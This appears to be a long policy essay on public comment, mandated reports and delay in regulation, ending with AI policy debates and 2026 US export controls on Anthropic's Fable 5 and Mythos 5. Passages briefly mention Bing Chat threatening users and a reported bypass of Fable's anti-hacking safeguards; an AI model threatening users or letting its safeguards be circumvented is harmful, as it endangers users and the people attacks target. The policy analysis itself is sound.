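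Models can also write comments, which might help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Spangher and colleagues built a test, DOCKETBench, to see how well models do this. They asked several models to comment on proposals from 558 federal dockets and compared the results with the comments people had submitted. The models' comments sounded much like real ones, but without special instructions only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one that a person had made.

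The models also agreed with some groups of commenters more than others. When GPT-4o mini and a real commenter addressed the same point, the model agreed with government commenters 68 percent of the time and with labor unions 38 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for the more capable GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68 percent of the time and with unions 61 percent. Both models are now well behind the best models, so the gap may have shrunk further.

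Spangher and colleagues trace part of the gap to subject matter. About three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with only 6 percent of the models'. Most of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, and it rarely argued from experience or opposed a proposal outright. Telling a model to write as a labor advocate did not remove the gap. A union member who asks a model for a first draft may therefore get a competent letter that leaves out the union's main point.

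DOCKETBench tests models as writers, so it does not show that a model sorting comments would neglect unions. It also compares a model working alone with people who knew their own situation. A worker who told the model about an accident at the plant would probably get a better letter. Easier drafting might help newcomers catch up in this way, but it also lets a well-funded group send far more material, which is how information capture works.

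### Remedies

A reply period lets people comment again after reading what others submitted. An outsider can then challenge a company's figures before officials rely on them. But organizations with permanent staff can use a second round most easily, so a reply period meant to reduce their advantage might increase it unless others get help.

Agencies can offset the cost of participating by paying people for their time or providing an expert to help them write. The Biden administration took some steps in this direction. An April 2023 order told agencies to make participation easier for communities they had neglected, and guidance that July urged them to involve the public before proposing a rule. Officials ran training sessions on how to comment, one with live interpretation in Spanish, Mandarin and American Sign Language. They also drafted a toolkit that covered paying participants.

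President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than two years after it was issued, which left little time to see whether it changed who took part or who succeeded. Holm and Goodwin's findings suggest that training alone would have had a limited effect. Courts mainly make agencies answer technical and legal arguments, but most individuals can offer only their experience. To give individuals more influence, an agency would have to help them turn that experience into evidence, or give it more weight than a court requires. Groups that an agency funds year after year could also become entrenched.

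Inviting more people may help. Australia, which has about half of Colombia's population, held 11 roundtables and a virtual town hall for 345 people, and it received seven times as many submissions as Colombia. But the events may not explain the difference, because Australia also allowed far more time, and an official inquiry into an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments published its report while the consultation was open. Meetings with officials look more promising, because the SEC's proposals closely matched the views of the few retail investors who had one. Those investors were probably unusual, though, and an agency could learn more by offering meetings to a random selection of the people who ask.

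Contact logs have the clearest evidence behind them, at least as a way to expose an imbalance. In these logs, an agency records each meeting, call and letter, including those before a proposal. Outsiders used the EPA's files to discover how far industry had dominated its early contacts. The logs did not correct the imbalance, which persisted through 15 years of rules. To show who had supplied a draft, an agency would have to publish the documents it received as well as the names and dates of its contacts.

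## When a mandated report obliges anyone to act

A legislature that orders a report can also specify what must happen once it arrives, but usually doesn't. The laws behind the FCC's 1998 report to Congress and the British copyright reports, for example, set deadlines but did not require any decision afterward.

The table groups mandated reports by their consequences. Three of the examples come from 2017 and 2018 laws that the Congressional Research Service examined.

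| What follows | Example | If the report is late or missing | If the recipient ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the report only informs | For five years, the Attorney General must give Congress annual figures on reports of suspicious drug orders | Nothing, unless someone in Congress notices and complains | Nothing |
| A reply | The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing within 90 days | There is nothing to answer | The Secretary has broken the law, but the recommendation still binds nobody |
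| Money or power becomes available | The Army could spend only half of its 2018 budget for upgrading M113 armored vehicles until it sent Congress a strategy | The other half stays frozen | The Army may spend the money |
| A waiting period | The Agriculture Department must notify two committees at least 30 days before it closes a field office of its conservation service | The office stays open | The department may close the office |
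| A trigger | If the Secretary of Agriculture finds that digital links give shoppers too little access to information about bioengineered food, the Secretary must provide further options | The duty does not arise | People harmed by the failure can sue |

The Army clause has no deadline and doesn't need one, because the Army wants the money. It lists what the strategy must cover, including costs and the vehicles' ability to survive an attack, but it does not require Congress to approve of the strategy. Other clauses require a certification, a formal statement that some condition holds. The content matters more in a certification, because an official who cannot honestly make the statement is supposed to go without the money or the power.

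A waiting period works like the fire alarm that McCubbins and colleagues described. The committees have a month to object, and if they do nothing, the agency goes ahead. A duty to reply is weaker still, because the Secretary of Transportation may refuse a safety recommendation. But the Secretary must explain the refusal, and NTIA did less than that for the people who commented on open-weight models.

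### Keeping track of the reports

Congress struggles to enforce even the simplest of these clauses because it often cannot tell which reports it is owed. More than half of the requirements that the Congressional Research Service counted in one Congress were in four laws, all very large defense or spending acts. Many more requirements appear only in the committee reports that accompany bills. Marchsteiner (2021), in *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress*, explains that these requirements do not have the force of law, though agencies may comply to stay on good terms with the committee.

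According to GAO's *DOD Should Collect More Stakeholder Input and Performance Data* (2022), the number of new reports and briefings that Congress required of the Defense Department rose from 513 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal year 2020. The office in charge took three to six months to find the requirements in new legislation and assign them, which can use up all of a 180-day deadline. Parts of the department therefore searched the laws themselves, often in days or weeks, and started work before the official assignment arrived.

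The office also assigned many reports to the wrong people. One part of the department told GAO that more than 90 percent of its assignments were correct, while another said it contested between a quarter and a half of them.

Nobody could say how often the department's reports were late, because officials did not track this consistently. The tracking system could also show a report as overdue after Congress had received it, because the office was slow to close the entry. About two-thirds of the active requirements had no fixed due date because they depended on another event. GAO recommended that the department set goals and collect data to measure its progress, and the department agreed.

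To make the reports easier to find, Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act in December 2022. It requires agencies to send many of their reports to the Government Publishing Office, which puts them online. The office also publishes a table showing when each report was due and when it arrived, so anyone can see which were late.

However, the table lists only reports that agencies have submitted, so it omits any that were never written. The Congressional Research Service pointed out this weakness in 2020, when the law was still a bill. Agencies also supply the due dates, and the law covers only reports that a statute requires, not those that only a committee report requested.

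Getting rid of unwanted reports has been difficult too. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024) describes a procedure that Congress set up in 2011. Each year, agencies identify reports they consider outdated or duplicative and ask the relevant committees whether they still use them. The White House budget office reviews the lists, and the president may then propose cuts to Congress. A bill to change the procedure would have made agencies justify each proposal and publish a list of the recurring reports they submit. Both chambers passed identical versions in different legislative packages, but as of December 2024 the bill had not become law.

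To find out whether a report changed anything, someone has to trace its effect on the decision it was meant to inform. Neither agencies nor committees are neutral judges of a report's usefulness, since an agency has an obvious reason to call it useless and a committee has little to gain by giving it up. On-time delivery doesn't show that anyone read the report.

### The bioengineered food trigger

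In July 2016 Congress ordered a national standard for telling shoppers about bioengineered food, which the law defines as food containing genetic material modified in certain ways in a laboratory. The law also overrode state labeling rules. Judge Collins (2025) recounts in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* that manufacturers could choose among words on the package, a symbol, and an electronic or digital link, usually a QR code that shoppers scan with a phone. A package with a link also had to carry a telephone number.

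Because shoppers might be unable to scan a QR code in the store, Congress told the Secretary of Agriculture to study the technological obstacles. If the Secretary then determined that consumers, "while shopping", would not have sufficient access to the information through digital links, the Secretary had to consult retailers and manufacturers and "provide additional and comparable options to access the bioengineering disclosure".

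The Agriculture Department hired Deloitte Consulting to do the study in 2017. The Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2022) quotes Deloitte's finding that technological challenges "prevented nearly all participants" from getting the information through a link. Some people did not know how to scan a code, and some stores lacked the infrastructure. The telephone numbers did not solve the problem. Deloitte suggested adding other ways to get the information, including a recorded message available at any hour and a text-message service.

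The department was consulting the public at the same time. In June 2017 it posted 30 questions about the whole standard and received more than 112,000 responses. A proposed rule in May 2018 drew about 14,000 more. In the final rule, published that December, the Secretary accepted that shoppers would not have sufficient access through digital links "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time", a determination that triggered the obligation to act.

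The department responded by letting manufacturers print an instruction to send a text message, as a fourth option alongside words, a symbol and a link. A company could still use a QR code without offering text messages, so a shopper who couldn't scan the code was no better off. The department said it had no authority to abolish the link, because the law required that it be an option.

Grocery retailers and advocacy groups sued in July 2020. The department argued that "additional and comparable options" meant options similar to a link, and that it had followed Deloitte's advice by adding text messages. That reading is possible from the words alone, but the Northern District of California rejected it in September 2022 because Congress had ordered the study to find out whether shoppers could use the links, and had required action only if they could not. The new options therefore had to make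 up for the links' shortcomings. The court also held that the law allowed only three forms of disclosure, so the department could not add a fourth.

The retailers had won, but the labels stayed the same because the judge sent the rules on links and text messages back to the department without striking them down. He was persuaded that striking them down would disrupt the food industry and shoppers' access to information. The department had no deadline for replacing the rules.

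The retailers appealed this part of the decision, and in October 2025 an appeals court agreed with them. Collins wrote that leaving the rules in place could hardly protect shoppers' access when the Secretary had found that access inadequate. Cancelling the rules would be costly for industry, since tens of thousands of products already carried digital links in 2018, but the court thought a delayed cancellation would address that cost and told the lower court to arrange one.

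The department had not appealed the ruling that its rules were unlawful, so the appeals court accepted that ruling without deciding whether it was correct. The meaning of the trigger therefore depends on one district judge's interpretation.

The lower court issued its final order on August 3, 2026, according to *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know in GMO/Bioengineered* (2026), a press release from the Center for Food Safety, one of the groups that had sued. Begley and Schultz (2026) report in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* that the rules on links and text messages will lapse on January 1, 2028. The government had asked for 2029. The old rules remain in force until the 2028 date, and a manufacturer may still rely on a QR code. The department said it planned to propose new rules for links and text messages in spring 2027.

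The same order cancels an exemption for highly refined ingredients in which tests cannot detect modified genetic material. Many more products may need labels as a result, according to *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (Zimmerman, 2026). That part of the case was unrelated to the study.

The links will have remained lawful for just over nine years after the Secretary found that they did not work. Even so, the trigger clause made a difference because it let a court enforce the Secretary's finding. Congress had expressly allowed digital links, so without the clause the retailers would have had little basis for objecting to them, and Deloitte's study would have been advice that the department could decline. The finding also helped the retailers on appeal, where the court used it to reject the argument for leaving the rules alone.

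By 2028 the finding will also be old, since Deloitte tested shoppers in 2017. People have probably become more used to scanning codes since then, so the courts may be enforcing the right remedy for a problem that has partly gone away. The Secretary limited the finding to conditions "at this time", but the trigger did not require a second study.

### A report that Congress could set aside

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, sent Congress a report on online privacy. It had surveyed commercial websites to see whether they told visitors what data they collected, gave them a choice about its use, let them see it, and kept it secure. Only about 20 percent of a random sample of busy sites did all four even in part, compared with 42 percent of the most popular sites. A divided commission concluded that self-regulation had not worked well enough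 and asked Congress to legislate.

The evidence was nearly as stark as Deloitte's, but nobody had to act on it. The FTC's statute lets it send Congress reports and recommend legislation, but does not oblige Congress to respond. Members introduced privacy bills, but Congress did not pass the general law the commission wanted. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to recommend such legislation and promised more enforcement of existing law. Many organizations were still asking for a federal privacy law when the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025.

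The lack of a duty to act does not fully explain this outcome. In June 1998 the FTC sent Congress an earlier report that recommended a law on children's privacy online, and Congress passed one that October, although that report did not oblige anyone to act either. Protecting children had wide support, while general privacy rules would have imposed costs on a young industry that many legislators were reluctant to regulate.

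A trigger could not have forced Congress to pass a privacy law, because one Congress cannot oblige a later one to legislate. A trigger can bind only others, such as an agency. In 1998, for example, Congress could have required the FTC to write rules imposing the four standards if fewer than half of busy websites met them by a certain date. Opponents would then have needed a new law to stop the rules, whereas in 2000 they only had to keep a bill from passing. But legislators who were not ready to regulate in 1998 might well have refused to vote for such a clause.

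### Drafting the clause

These cases suggest that a mandate should name who has to act on the report as well as who receives it. Naming only "Congress" as the recipient is a poor choice, because the Congressional Research Service notes that such reports generally go to one committee in each chamber and may not reach others that need them.

The report should address a question with an observable answer. Whether shoppers can get certain information in a store is a good example, because researchers can watch them try. The law still left the Secretary to judge what counted as "sufficient" access, and that judgment would have mattered more if half the participants had succeeded. NTIA did not set thresholds in its plan for open-weight models. A legislature can set a threshold itself, but it may have little idea which number to choose when the technology is new.

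The report also needs a deadline. A calendar date is easy to check, but the agency loses time if the law takes longer to pass than expected. Counting from the law's enactment gives the agency the full period. Congress has a harder time monitoring deadlines that depend on less visible events, such as an official's decision to waive a rule.

If the legislature cannot agree in advance on what should follow a report, it can at least require an official to accept or reject each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons. The official can still reject all of them, but the refusal is then public, and opponents know whom to argue with.

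A default determines what happens if no report arrives. Under the 2016 food law, the duty to provide more options depended on a finding by the Secretary, so a company that liked QR codes had no reason to push for a quick study. If the law had instead barred anyone from relying on a link alone until the Secretary found that shoppers could use it, those companies would have pressed for a prompt study. The Army's frozen budget works the same way. But the alternative default in the food law would have unfairly punished manufacturers for the department's delay, and an agency rushing to lift a ban may accept a poor study.

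The food case adds one more requirement, a precise description of the action. The phrase "provide additional and comparable options" left unclear whether the options were for manufacturers or shoppers. A sentence requiring every package with a link to carry a text-message number as well would have removed the main issue in the lawsuit over links, and might have prevented years of argument in court about the remedy.

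### The temptation to shade findings

A trigger gives people a reason to want a particular answer. If a finding will cost their agency money or force it into a fight with an industry, officials may be tempted to define the question narrowly, choose a convenient sample or call weak evidence inconclusive. They can be frank when a report has no consequences. On this view, adding a trigger makes action more likely after an adverse finding but also makes adverse findings less common.

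Certifications have the same weakness. In 1981 Congress required the president, as a condition of military aid to El Salvador, to certify every six months that the country's government was making a serious effort to respect human rights. President Reagan certified this in January 1982, the day after two leading American newspapers reported that Salvadoran soldiers had massacred hundreds of villagers at El Mozote. The aid continued because the administration considered the war too important to risk losing the money, and the law let the administration itself decide whether the condition had been met.

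The Secretary of Agriculture was in a similar position in 2018 because he both made the finding and had to act on it, yet he made the adverse finding. Digital links mattered far less to the government than a war did, an outside firm had done the study, and the department had invited comments on it after publication. Nearly all the participants had been unable to get the information, so it would have been hard to call their access sufficient. The department conceded that access was insufficient, then chose a remedy that required almost nothing of companies using links. Pressure to avoid a burdensome result may therefore affect the response instead of the findings, and a court can more easily see it there.

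One honest finding does not show how often agencies distort other findings to avoid triggering a duty to act. A study shaded in this way looks much like one that found no problem, and it creates no duty that anyone could enforce.

A legislature can reduce the temptation by assigning the measurement to someone who will not have to act on it, and by requiring the method to be published before the results are known. It can also order a second opinion, as a 2018 aviation law did when it required the Transportation Security Administration to send its strategy for surface transportation inspectors to GAO as well as to Congress, and gave GAO 180 days to review it. Outside authors have interests too, since a consulting firm may hope for another contract from the agency it is judging. But if the firm publishes its data, a company or advocacy group that doubts the finding can check it.

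## When asking first is delay

Even a report that triggers further action has no effect until it is delivered. People who want action sooner call this waiting period a delay, but they use the word for situations that have little in common.

The time between ordering an inquiry and making a decision does no harm if nobody was ready to decide. NTIA took nine months to report on open-weight models, for example, but this didn't hold up any restriction.

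Displacement is the use of a study or consultation in place of a decision officials would otherwise have made. To show displacement, a researcher needs evidence that a decision was close, such as a finished draft, a bill with enough votes, or an official with the power and intention to act. The length of the inquiry is poor evidence, because a three-month study can displace a decision if an election falls in the second month.

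An agency can also answer its question correctly and on time but describe a technology that has since changed.

Finally, waiting is sometimes worthwhile because the information prevents a mistake that would have done more harm than the delay. The British government in effect made this claim in its copyright reports when it put off reform to gather more evidence. Nearly everyone who postpones a decision makes the same claim, so it helps to know the conditions under which it holds.

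### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can control it cheaply but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around it, and control has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

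The commission would not have learned about smog or suburbs by consulting twice as many people. An early inquiry can collect what people already know, but much of what a government needs to know is not yet known by anyone. Collingridge therefore favored decisions that are easy to reverse over reliance on prediction, so that a government can correct its mistakes as it discovers them.

The dilemma is only a tendency, so how much a government loses by waiting depends on the case. Late control can work, as it did when governments removed lead from petrol after most of the world's cars had run on it for decades. Early knowledge is also sometimes good enough to act on. Chemists warned about damage to the ozone layer before anyone had measured the hole over Antarctica.

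### What waiting costs

Suppose a new technology has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do 60 units of harm unless the government restricts it. A restriction would itself do 10 units of harm, through lost benefits and enforcement spending, whether or not the technology is dangerous.

Restricting now leads to a loss of 10, while never restricting leads to a loss of 0.3 × 60, or 18 on average. A government that had to choose today and couldn't expect to learn more should restrict.

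Now suppose an inquiry will reveal the truth, and the government will restrict the technology only if it is dangerous. If it is, a fraction *f* of the harm will have occurred by then. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (60*f* + 10), or 3 + 18*f*, which is less than the loss of 10 from restricting immediately if *f* is below 7/18, or about 0.39. Waiting can therefore be better on average even if more than a third of the harm occurs first, because there is a 70% chance that it avoids an unnecessary restriction.

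Officials may ignore the findings. Let *q* be the probability that they act on a finding of danger. Even if the inquiry finishes before any harm occurs, the expected loss from waiting is then 18 − 15*q*, which is below 10 only if *q* exceeds 8/15, or about 0.53. If harm may also occur before the inquiry finishes, the expected loss is 18 − 15*q* + 18*fq*. The table gives some values of this expression, and waiting is the better choice only where the value is below 10.

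| Share of harm done before the findings (*f*) | Always acted on (*q* = 1) | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| 0.2 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| 0.4 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 13.3 | 14.9 |

A slow inquiry therefore needs a firmer commitment to act than a quick one. If a fifth of the harm will occur before the findings arrive, officials must be about 70 percent likely to act on them.

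The example generously assumes that the inquiry is free and always right, that a restriction stops all the remaining harm, and that the government knows the probability of danger. It also assumes that the government cares only about averages, which is hard to defend when the worst case is a catastrophe, and that a restriction costs the same later as now, which Collingridge denied. If the cost doubles to 20 during the inquiry, waiting costs 6 + 18*f* and is worthwhile only if *f* is below about 0.22.

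A government can also restrict the technology while it studies it. Suppose this temporary restriction costs 2 if the technology proves safe and the government lifts it, and the full 10 if the technology proves dangerous and the restriction stays. The average cost is 4.4, which is lower than the average cost of waiting when *f* is above about 0.08. But if officials never lift the restriction, even when the findings are good, it costs 10, the same as a permanent one.

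### Whether procedure slows decisions

Since about 1990, legal scholars have argued that American rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies take far too long to issue rules, or stop trying. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compared the rules that the Interior Department's agencies proposed from 1950 to 1975 with those they proposed from 1976 to 1990.

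The later rules took longer. Before 1976, agencies finished about 80 percent of rules within 200 days of the proposal and 90 percent within a year. Afterwards they finished about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90 percent. Yet only 17 rules in the whole set, less than 1 percent, took five years or more. Agencies completed nearly the same share of their proposals in both periods, 89 percent in the earlier one and 88 percent in the later one.

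Agencies spent part of the extra time explaining their rules. The National Park Service's final rules averaged 849 words in the early period and 4,014 in the later one, partly because agencies now had to answer comments. In a typical rule from 1959, the agency said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".

Whether two years is too long depends on the standard. Yackee and Yackee took theirs from the ossification literature itself, which had treated one to two years as normal and five as troubling. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, instead judged agencies by whether they meet the deadlines Congress sets, and argued that they rarely do.

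The rules on endangered species partly support him. The law requires the Fish and Wildlife Service to finish or withdraw certain proposals within a year unless it gets an extension. It finished a little under 60 percent of its endangered-species proposals in that time, compared with nearly all its other proposals. Yackee and Yackee suggest that missing the deadline may have few consequences for the agency, though their data do not separate the rules that had a deadline from those that did not. Endangered-species rules also involve harder science and more political conflict. A deadline probably matters more when someone can sue over it, as groups did to make the EPA issue its air pollution rules.

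These figures are little help in assessing requests for comment, because they measure time only from the publication of a proposal. An agency that spends six years asking questions and then finishes a rule ten months after proposing it counts as fast. The study also excludes withdrawn proposals from its measure of duration, and it cannot detect rules that agencies were afraid to propose.

European research comes closer to the question, because the European Commission consults the public before it proposes a law. Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013), in *The effect of stakeholder involvement on legislative duration*, found that consultation made the later legislative process less efficient, although one might expect it to save time by settling disputes early. This may be partly because contentious laws attract both more consultation and longer negotiation. Chalmers (2014), in *In over their heads*,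 argues that the effect also depends on whether decision-makers have enough staff to process the submissions. If so, a government worried about delay could hire more staff to read submissions instead of consulting less.

### Engineered crops

The Agriculture Department's rules on engineered crops took far longer than these averages suggest. The original 1987 rules relied on the plant-pest test in the 1986 framework. The pest was often a bacterium that scientists use to carry genes into plant cells. A 2000 law gave the department broader powers, including some over harmful weeds, and the department set out to modernize the rules.

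| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | The department proposed new rules that would also have used its powers over weeds |
| 2015 | After tens of thousands of comments, it withdrew the proposal and said it would start a fresh discussion |
| January 2017 | It published a second proposal in the last days of the Obama administration |
| November 2017 | The Trump administration withdrew it |
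| June 2019 | The department published a third proposal |
| May 2020 | It issued a final rule, which exempted some plants that conventional breeding could also have produced |
| December 2024 | A federal judge in California set the rule aside, and the older rules returned |

Sixteen years after the first proposal, developers were again working under a test from the 1980s.

The comment procedure explains little of the delay. The department took eleven months to turn its third proposal into a final rule, including the time it spent on some 6,000 comments. Under Yackee and Yackee's method, that rule would probably count as quick, and the two withdrawn proposals would not be counted.

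The withdrawal in 2015 is better evidence of displacement, because the department had a complete draft and the legal power to issue it but chose more discussion. However, some critics had attacked the draft for covering too much and others for covering too little, so without that discussion the department might have kept the old rules.

Meanwhile, developers learned to engineer plants without any material from plant pests, and the department told them that its rules did not apply. It gave this answer about a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass in 2011 and a mushroom edited with CRISPR in 2016. Researchers had not yet developed CRISPR editing when the department wrote its 2008 proposal, so officials could not have learned much about gene editing from comments on it. Other crops still went through years of review because their developers had used the familiar bacterium.

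Despite the long process, the final rule failed in court because the judge found that the department had not properly justified its exemptions. An agency that changes its position has to explain why, and the department had taken many earlier positions over three proposals in eleven years. It went back to the system it had tried to replace, in which developers of covered plants petition for release from regulation.

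In the worked example's terms, *f* was high for products that escaped review if any of them were harmful, though no disaster followed. Delay can also prolong unnecessary restrictions. Developers of harmless crops probably bore the larger loss, because they remained subject to a restriction that the department itself had proposed to loosen.

### The internet tax moratorium

In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out electronic commerce. The act also gave an Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce, with 19 members from government and business, 18 months to recommend a permanent policy.

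The commission reported on time in April 2000 but failed at its main task. The act required a two-thirds majority for formal recommendations, and the commission could not reach one on the central questions. A group that included most of the business members wanted to extend the moratorium and limit states' power to tax online sales, while several governors and local officials feared losing revenue. The report set out the majority's proposals anyway.

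Congress then extended the three-year moratorium repeatedly, letting it lapse twice, and made it permanent in 2016, more than 17 years after it began. It did so although the study meant to inform the policy had ended in disagreement.

The pause favored internet companies and their customers, who already had what they wanted while it lasted and so had little reason to compromise in the commission. Each extension also made a future tax look like an increase. Congress may still have been right to protect a young industry, and many legislators supported the ban on its merits, but the commission's findings did not determine the outcome.

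The commission also studied whether states could make distant sellers collect ordinary sales tax. The moratorium did not cover that tax, but a 1992 Supreme Court decision barred states from requiring sellers with no physical presence in the state to collect it. Congress could have changed this but never did. The Court overturned the decision in 2018, two decades after Congress ordered the study. The delay was long, but the study did not clearly displace action by Congress, which had been just as divided before it created the commission.

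### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts on AI. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that policymakers should take "highly committal" measures only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. It proposed four milestones: a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to conditions.

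In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and there is no data on kinds of accidents that have never happened.

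They add that industries have long used calls for more research to put off regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it proves less about AI, because by 1965 the evidence against tobacco was already strong and the industry was denying it. The dispute over some of the most serious AI risks is about harms that have not occurred.

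Casper and colleagues also call the 2024 article's milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them, and they note that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies, which the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument, but they do not refute it.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, for example by banning a release. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which cost less and produce the missing evidence. By their count in February 2025,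 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 process measures they list, while the US and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

The worked example partly supports them. Without further information, the best choice costs 10. If the government could learn the truth at once and always acted on it, the average cost would fall to 3. A reporting rule that revealed the truth immediately would therefore be worth passing at any cost below 7. Real reporting rules reveal much less. A company may file hundreds of pages with little useful information in them, and an agency needs staff who can recognize when that has happened. Casper and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They point out that lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and they want courts and the public to be able to examine the documents.

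A process rule can also displace a substantive one, because legislators who have required companies to report accidents can say they have dealt with AI, much as they can after ordering a study.

Bommasani and his co-authors published a new version, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in the journal *Science* in July 2025. It argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. Three of its 20 authors were new, and all three had worked on the California report that Bommasani and colleagues finished the month before.

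The two groups are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to require more information now, and both accept that strict limits may need more support. Casper and colleagues worry more that damage will occur while officials wait for proof, or that officials will never act on it, so in effect they expect a higher *f* and a lower *q*. Their opponents worry more about committing to a costly rule that later evidence shows to be wrong. More research on AI would not settle all of this disagreement, because *q* depends on how governments behave.

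### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has produced both a very slow consultation and a very fast order. It directed the US government to identify emerging technologies essential to national security so that the Commerce Department could control their export. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires this process to include notice and comment, but it also permits interim controls.

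Congress had chosen this process over a tougher proposal. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, bills from 2017 would have let a government committee review certain investments by American companies abroad, and the consultation was meant to address the same concerns. In November 2018 Commerce asked the public how to identify emerging technologies and listed AI among the candidates, but it proposed no controls. In August 2020 it also asked about "foundational" technologies.

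By June 2021 Commerce still had not produced the list that Congress wanted. In *Unfinished Business*, a report for a commission that advises Congress on China, Rafaelof (2021) complained of significant delay and an unclear method. Commerce answered that it had published four rules on emerging technologies and had more on the way, according to the news report *U.S. agency not doing its job to halt tech to China's military*. So some controls had gone ahead even though the consultation had not produced the list.

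Five years later, Commerce used the same law without consulting the public. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Commerce ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

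The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such letters take effect immediately and avoid notice-and-comment rulemaking. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that this letter cited the 2018 act's provision on interim controls. The article also expresses doubt that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.

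The government had consulted before acting, but privately, and its main informant, Amazon, was an investor in Anthropic. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that Amazon's chief executive told the White House on June 11 that people could get around Fable's safeguards. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. Senior officials then spent about a day urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Nobody outside could test Amazon's claim before the order took effect.

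The two sides disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Rozenshtein. An official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government could have made the comparison itself in a few days.

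Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to Spencer Fane, the company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. The government got a fix and several commitments in 18 days, faster than it would have through any public consultation.

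Acting quickly also caused problems. Customers everywhere lost access for almost three weeks, and the new filter wrongly blocks harmless programming requests more often. The digital-rights group EFF objected that security teams could not use the best models to find and repair flaws, while models with similar hacking abilities stayed available. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that foreign customers would learn not to depend on American AI.

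The order against Anthropic may also have changed how other companies behave. Ten days earlier, the president had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat. It also reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The center is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI might have agreed without a threat. Still, companies now have to meet a standard that the public has had no chance to comment on.

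If officials believed that attackers could use Fable at once, a 30-day comment period made no sense, because much of the harm might have occurred before it closed. But they could have taken comments after acting. Commerce could have published its reasons along with the order, invited evidence on whether other models posed the same risk, and set a date for the controls to expire unless renewed. It could also have prepared earlier. In 2018 it had asked the public about controlling AI, and it could have used the answers to develop criteria for assessing Amazon's report.
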